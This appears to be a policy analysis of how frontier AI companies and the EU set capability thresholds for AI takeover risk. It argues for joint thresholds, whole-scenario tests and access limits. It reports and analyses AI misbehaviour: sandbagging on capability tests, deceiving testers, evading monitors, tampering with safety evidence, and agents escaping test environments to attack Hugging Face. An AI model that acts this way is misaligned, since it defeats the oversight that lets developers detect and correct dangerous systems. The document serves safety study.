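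OpenAI dropped persuasion from the framework in April 2025. OpenAI tracks a capability only if its risk meets five criteria. One is that the harm could be severe, meaning thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI decided that persuasion did not meet the criteria and handles it through other rules, such as a ban on using its products for political campaigning.

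That decision is reasonable if persuasion has to cause the harm by itself. But a capability that is harmless by itself can still be the last one a takeover needs, and testing how much harm each capability could do alone will tend to miss it.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, divides the dangers differently.

| Area | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
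| Weapons | Two levels for biological and chemical weapons, with nuclear weapons under study | One threshold for known and one for novel chemical or biological weapons |
| Hacking | Two levels | No separate threshold |
| Persuasion | Outside the framework | No separate threshold |
| AI research | Two levels | One threshold |
| Loss of control | Autonomy, self-replication and undermining safeguards under study | One threshold for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings |

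A company can act even when its policy lacks a relevant threshold. In November 2026, Anthropic postponed a model's release by six weeks and limited employees' use of it. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reports that the company feared misuse and unauthorised actions, such as hacking by the model itself.

A threshold also doesn't guarantee much. Anthropic separates its own plans from the stronger measures it recommends for the whole industry, and it does not promise to follow those recommendations if its competitors don't. The stronger measures call for developers to provide a "strong argument" that their models are safe, but they don't specify in advance which tests would establish this. The blogger thezvi objects in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that relying on a policy this flexible, which the company can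 change at any time, amounts to trusting Anthropic.

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds "critical capability levels". Karnofsky quotes one from 2024, which covers AI that could significantly help a non-expert develop known biological threats. In September 2025 the company added a level for harmful manipulation. According to Stix and colleagues, the company also assesses abilities an AI could use to undermine human control.

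The European Union's Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI lists four systemic risks that companies must assess and reduce: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; offensive hacking; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. The Code therefore covers persuasion, for which neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has a separate threshold. Stix and colleagues point out that loss of control, as the Code defines it, can be reversible, so the category is wider than takeover. OpenAI (2026) has published a separate document on how its practices fit the Code and California's frontier AI law, but its approach is still based on the Preparedness Framework.

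### Where the policies already combine capabilities

Anthropic's threshold for misaligned AI applies to systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have a moderate capacity for acting autonomously and deceiving people. Together, these conditions must make it plausible that the AI could carry out sabotage that irreversibly raised the odds of a later global catastrophe. Anthropic expects the threshold to apply first to AI used inside AI companies, where it might interfere with the training of its successors or with the evidence about their safety.

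This is close to what Agent-4 does in *AI 2027*. The threshold doesn't require the AI to be superhuman at anything. Its weakness is that "extensive" and "moderate" aren't quantified, so two honest evaluators could disagree about whether a model had crossed it.

OpenAI's framework considers capabilities in combination in a few places. It warns that a model able both to hack past the company's own safeguards and to work alone for long periods could make it impossible for OpenAI to track any other risk. The framework calls the ability to work alone for long periods "long-range autonomy" and includes in it deceiving people where a plan requires it, so it still covers some persuasion under that name.

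But OpenAI defines self-replication, another ability it is studying, in a way that excludes combinations. It would fully track self-replication if an AI could survive, gather resources and cause severe harm without using any capability the framework already tracks. An AI that could do all this only with the help of hacking would not fit the definition, although hacking is the most obvious way for an AI to get onto new computers.

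A critic complains in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that a High score triggers safeguards against misalignment only for hacking. OpenAI suggests, as a possible remedy, requiring a report on such safeguards for any model that scores High in any tracked area. That would still leave out a model that scored just below High in every area.

In August 2026, after the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) acknowledged that the company needed to go beyond its existing framework. OpenAI said it would revise the framework to better reflect future models' capabilities and the environments they operate in.

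### Evidence about one property at a time

Tests of whether an AI could escape human control have mostly studied one property at a time. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 19 studies covering eight properties that might contribute to loss of control, including persuasion, self-preservation, strategic deception and autonomous replication.

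For each property in each study, three of the researchers separately judged whether the test measured what it was supposed to, whether it covered the whole property, and whether the result would hold in the real world. They settled disagreements by majority vote. A serious failure on any of these questions made the evidence "speculative", however striking the result.

Uuk and colleagues conclude that loss of control is "weakly plausible". This label describes the quality and direction of the evidence, not a probability. They gave the same label to six of the eight properties, including persuasion. They rated the evidence on autonomous replication as speculative because there was one study for and one against. They rated situational awareness as weakly implausible, but more generous scoring could have made it weakly plausible.

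No study did well at showing that its results would hold in the real world. The models were also from mid-2025 or earlier, so the review provides little evidence about the agents that got out of their test environments in July 2026.

Uuk and colleagues list as a limitation that they assessed each property individually, without modelling how the properties jointly contribute to loss of control. Better studies of the same kind would have the same limitation. If one model deceives its testers and a different model copies itself to a new server, those results don't show that any single model can do both, or do both as part of one plan.

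They also warn that the evidence for loss of control may look weaker than the evidence for simpler risks, even when the danger is comparable. A regulator who demands equally direct evidence for every risk would therefore tend to act late on a danger that needs several capabilities. A regulator could also make the opposite mistake and treat weak evidence for six properties as strong evidence for the combination.

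Stix and colleagues left thresholds and combinations of capabilities out of their playbook because they thought too little is known about how an AI's capabilities and tendencies contribute to loss of control. They focused instead on what people allow an AI to do.

### The case for separate thresholds

Companies wrote most of these thresholds to prevent misuse by people, and judging one capability at a time makes more sense for that purpose. A human criminal already has hands, money, a motive and the ability to plan. The criminal may lack only expertise, so an AI that supplies it can be enough to make the crime feasible.

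Such crimes could do enormous harm without any AI taking over. OpenAI's researchers used GPT-6 Cyber, which the company released to vetted customers in November 2026, to find 81 serious, previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser. According to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*, the model also helped them develop working attacks on 948 flaws in Linux, the operating system that runs much of the internet. Waiting for the model to become persuasive before restricting access to it would be absurd.

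Single capabilities are also easier to test than combinations, though the advantage shrinks as models improve. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research. It added that ruling this out was becoming harder and depended on more subjective judgements than it would like.

An alarm can be useful even when it gives no date for a takeover. By August 2026, OpenAI had preliminary evidence that Astra might be at the Critical level for hacking. Partly for this reason, it paused one kind of training on its newest models for two weeks, kept its largest planned training run on hold, and extended its monitoring. These steps would make many takeover routes harder, whichever capability those routes still lacked. But the alarm was late in one respect, because agents had attacked Hugging Face in July, before OpenAI had rated any model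 Critical.

The view that general ability makes the order unimportant gives a further reason to set thresholds for AI research. Anthropic argues that automated AI research could make all the other dangers in its policy develop very quickly. It would consider the threshold crossed if AI could replace all of the company's researchers at a competitive cost, or if progress doubled in speed and automation was plausibly a substantial cause. METR's uncertain estimate of the speedup at Anthropic is close to that doubling. If this threshold works as intended, it gives warning of persuasion, hacking and weapons design together, but less warning of physical leverage.

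### What defenders have to guard

Defenders should respond differently to takeover routes that share a requirement than to routes that don't. Suppose three routes have nothing in common, and the defence against each has an independent 90% chance of holding. The chance that all three hold is about 73%. Making one defence perfect raises this only to 81%, since the AI can still use either of the other routes.

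If all three routes depend on one capability, a single defence that denies the AI that capability protects against all three routes 90% of the time. Spending the money for three defences on that one might work better. If there is only one route and it needs three capabilities, the defender can try to deny each capability. The AI then gets through only if all three defences fail, which happens 0.1% of the time if the failures are independent.

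*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* similarly warns that although blocking an essential step in a pathway reduces the risk from that pathway, analysts must look for alternative routes and shared vulnerabilities before they can say anything about the overall risk.

The capabilities needed for the most takeover routes are awkward to withhold from AI systems. Companies are trying to sell long-term planning, for example, because customers want agents that can finish long tasks. The ability to hide from developers is a better one to withhold, because most of the plans described so far require the AI to stay hidden for a while, and no honest customer needs an AI that can do this.

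Since July 2026, OpenAI has monitored its most capable models, partly to keep them from acting in secret. Programs inspect the models' internal activity and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators. If the investigators find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system alerts staff, who must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimates that monitoring increases the computing power needed for the monitored activity by about 20%. Monitoring would not stop an AI that was strong enough to take over openly.

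### Relying on a missing capability

If a takeover needs persuasion, intrusion and physical leverage together, a company might argue that its model is safe because it lacks one of these capabilities. The argument is valid, but preventing a takeover then depends entirely on one judgement about what the model can't do.

That judgement may be wrong. Suppose evaluators have a 10% chance of missing a dangerous capability that a model has. If they assess five such models and their mistakes are independent, there is a 41% chance that they miss it at least once. A model might also hide the capability by doing badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI suggests dealing with this by assuming that the model is as capable as it could plausibly be. This is sensible, but it makes it harder to take reassurance from a capability that seems to be missing.

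The AI may also find a substitute for a capability it lacks. A company might rely on its model being unable to talk an employee into revealing a password, but the model could instead find a password that somebody has left exposed online, as an agent did before the attack on Hugging Face. If there is a 10% chance that evaluators have missed the capability and an independent 20% chance that the AI can do without it, the defence has a 28% chance of failing.

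A lack of physical leverage is a particularly unreliable barrier to AI takeover. A company could correctly conclude in January that its model controls no machines, and a customer could connect the same model to a fleet of drones in June.

A stronger argument has several parts. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably limit most of the harm if either judgement were wrong. If each part had an independent 10% chance of being wrong, the chance of all three being wrong would be one in a thousand.

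An AI developer's safeguards may not be independent. A model that was much better at deception than anyone realised could do badly on purpose in capability tests, appear well behaved in tests of its goals, and evade monitoring. Anthropic's policy anticipates a version of this problem. Once AI does much of the research behind a safety assessment, the company recommends allowing for the possibility that AI has tampered with the evidence.

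### Joint thresholds

A joint threshold would require action when a model reached certain levels of two or more capabilities. A company might, for example, require extra monitoring for a model that can both break into a well-defended network and work for 40 hours without help. This threshold would cover the combination of capabilities that a route needs, and it would avoid some of the false alarms that come from lowering each threshold separately.

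Setting thresholds for combinations of properties requires knowing which combinations matter. Eight properties make 28 pairs and 56 groups of three, and the level at which one property becomes dangerous may depend on the level of another. A threshold for hacking and autonomy would also not cover an AI that took over through persuasion and autonomy.

Joint thresholds also fail more often than separate ones when tests can miss dangerous capabilities. Suppose a model has three such capabilities, and each has its own test with an independent 90% chance of detecting it. A policy that requires action when any one test is positive will catch the model 99.9% of the time, while one that requires all three to be positive will catch it only 73% of the time. It is therefore safer to add a joint threshold to separate thresholds than to replace them with it, unless the separate ones cause so many false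 alarms that people have stopped responding.

### Tests of whole scenarios

Evaluators could instead ask an AI to carry out a whole plan in a controlled setting. For example, the AI might start with an ordinary employee's access to a simulated company. It would have to gain more access, mislead simulated managers, keep the monitors from noticing, and still be in control a month later. This would test whether the AI can combine its capabilities and recover from mistakes, which evaluators can't learn from separate scores for each capability.

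Karnofsky proposed something similar for single areas. He called his tests "limit evals", meaning the hardest tests that are practical to run. In one, an AI would guide an amateur through a harmless task as difficult as making a chemical or biological weapon. Because such tests are expensive, he also suggested building cheaper ones that a model would have to pass first. Failing a cheaper test would be evidence that the model would fail the full one. For takeover, this works only if the cheaper test covers a step the AI can't avoid.

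A failed attempt also gives little reassurance when an AI can try many times. If a model fails a scenario in all of 20 independent runs, its true success rate could still be as high as about 14%, at 95% confidence. Even a far lower rate would matter to a company that runs thousands of agents.

Realism is a harder problem. For the most dangerous properties, Uuk and colleagues suspect that no responsible test can be realistic enough to show what would happen outside it. Simulated managers may be easier to fool than real ones, a model that recognises the test may behave differently, and evaluators can test only the scenarios they have thought of. Giving an AI real internet access makes a test more realistic, but agents with such access targeted real people in the British government's hacking test.

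### Limits on access and permissions

A company or regulator could limit an AI's uses, access and permissions instead of measuring its capabilities. Stix and colleagues recommend this because it doesn't depend on knowing which capabilities lead to loss of control. They consider where people use the AI and for what purpose, what resources and tools it can reach, and what it is authorised to do with them. An AI should have only the permissions its task requires. For instance, someone using an AI to sort hospital appointments could let it read the calendar but not send payments or install software.

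A regulator could measure this by counting the accounts, networks and machines an AI can reach, and checking which actions need a person's approval. Such limits can protect against routes that nobody has thought of. They can also turn a plan that needs one success into one that needs several. If two barriers each have an independent 10% chance of failing, an AI that must get past both succeeds 1% of the time. After the July break-in, OpenAI redesigned its network controls so that compromising one task or service would not by itself give an AI unauthorised access to the internet or other internal networks.

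Limits on an AI's access depend on the software and people that enforce them. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were supposed to be isolated but were not, so a list of their permissions would have been a poor guide to what they could do. An AI that is good at hacking can break through technical limits, and Stix and colleagues warn that a more advanced AI might manipulate its users into giving it more access. Access limits therefore work worst against AIs that are good at hacking and persuasion, so a company that relies on these limits still has to test for both skills.

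Permissions that look safe for each agent can also be dangerous in combination. An agent that can read email and another that can make payments could together commit a fraud that neither could commit alone, if they found a way to communicate. A regulator would have to assess the combined access of all the agents that might cooperate, including copies of the same model working for different customers.

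Commercial pressure works against tight limits, because an AI that must ask permission for every action saves people less time. Stix and colleagues expect companies and governments to give AI broader access and more important work as it improves. They call the likely result a "state of vulnerability", in which an AI has, or could get, enough capabilities, resources and permissions to cause loss of control if something goes wrong. A society could reach that state by connecting existing models to more of its machines, even if no model crosses a new capability threshold.
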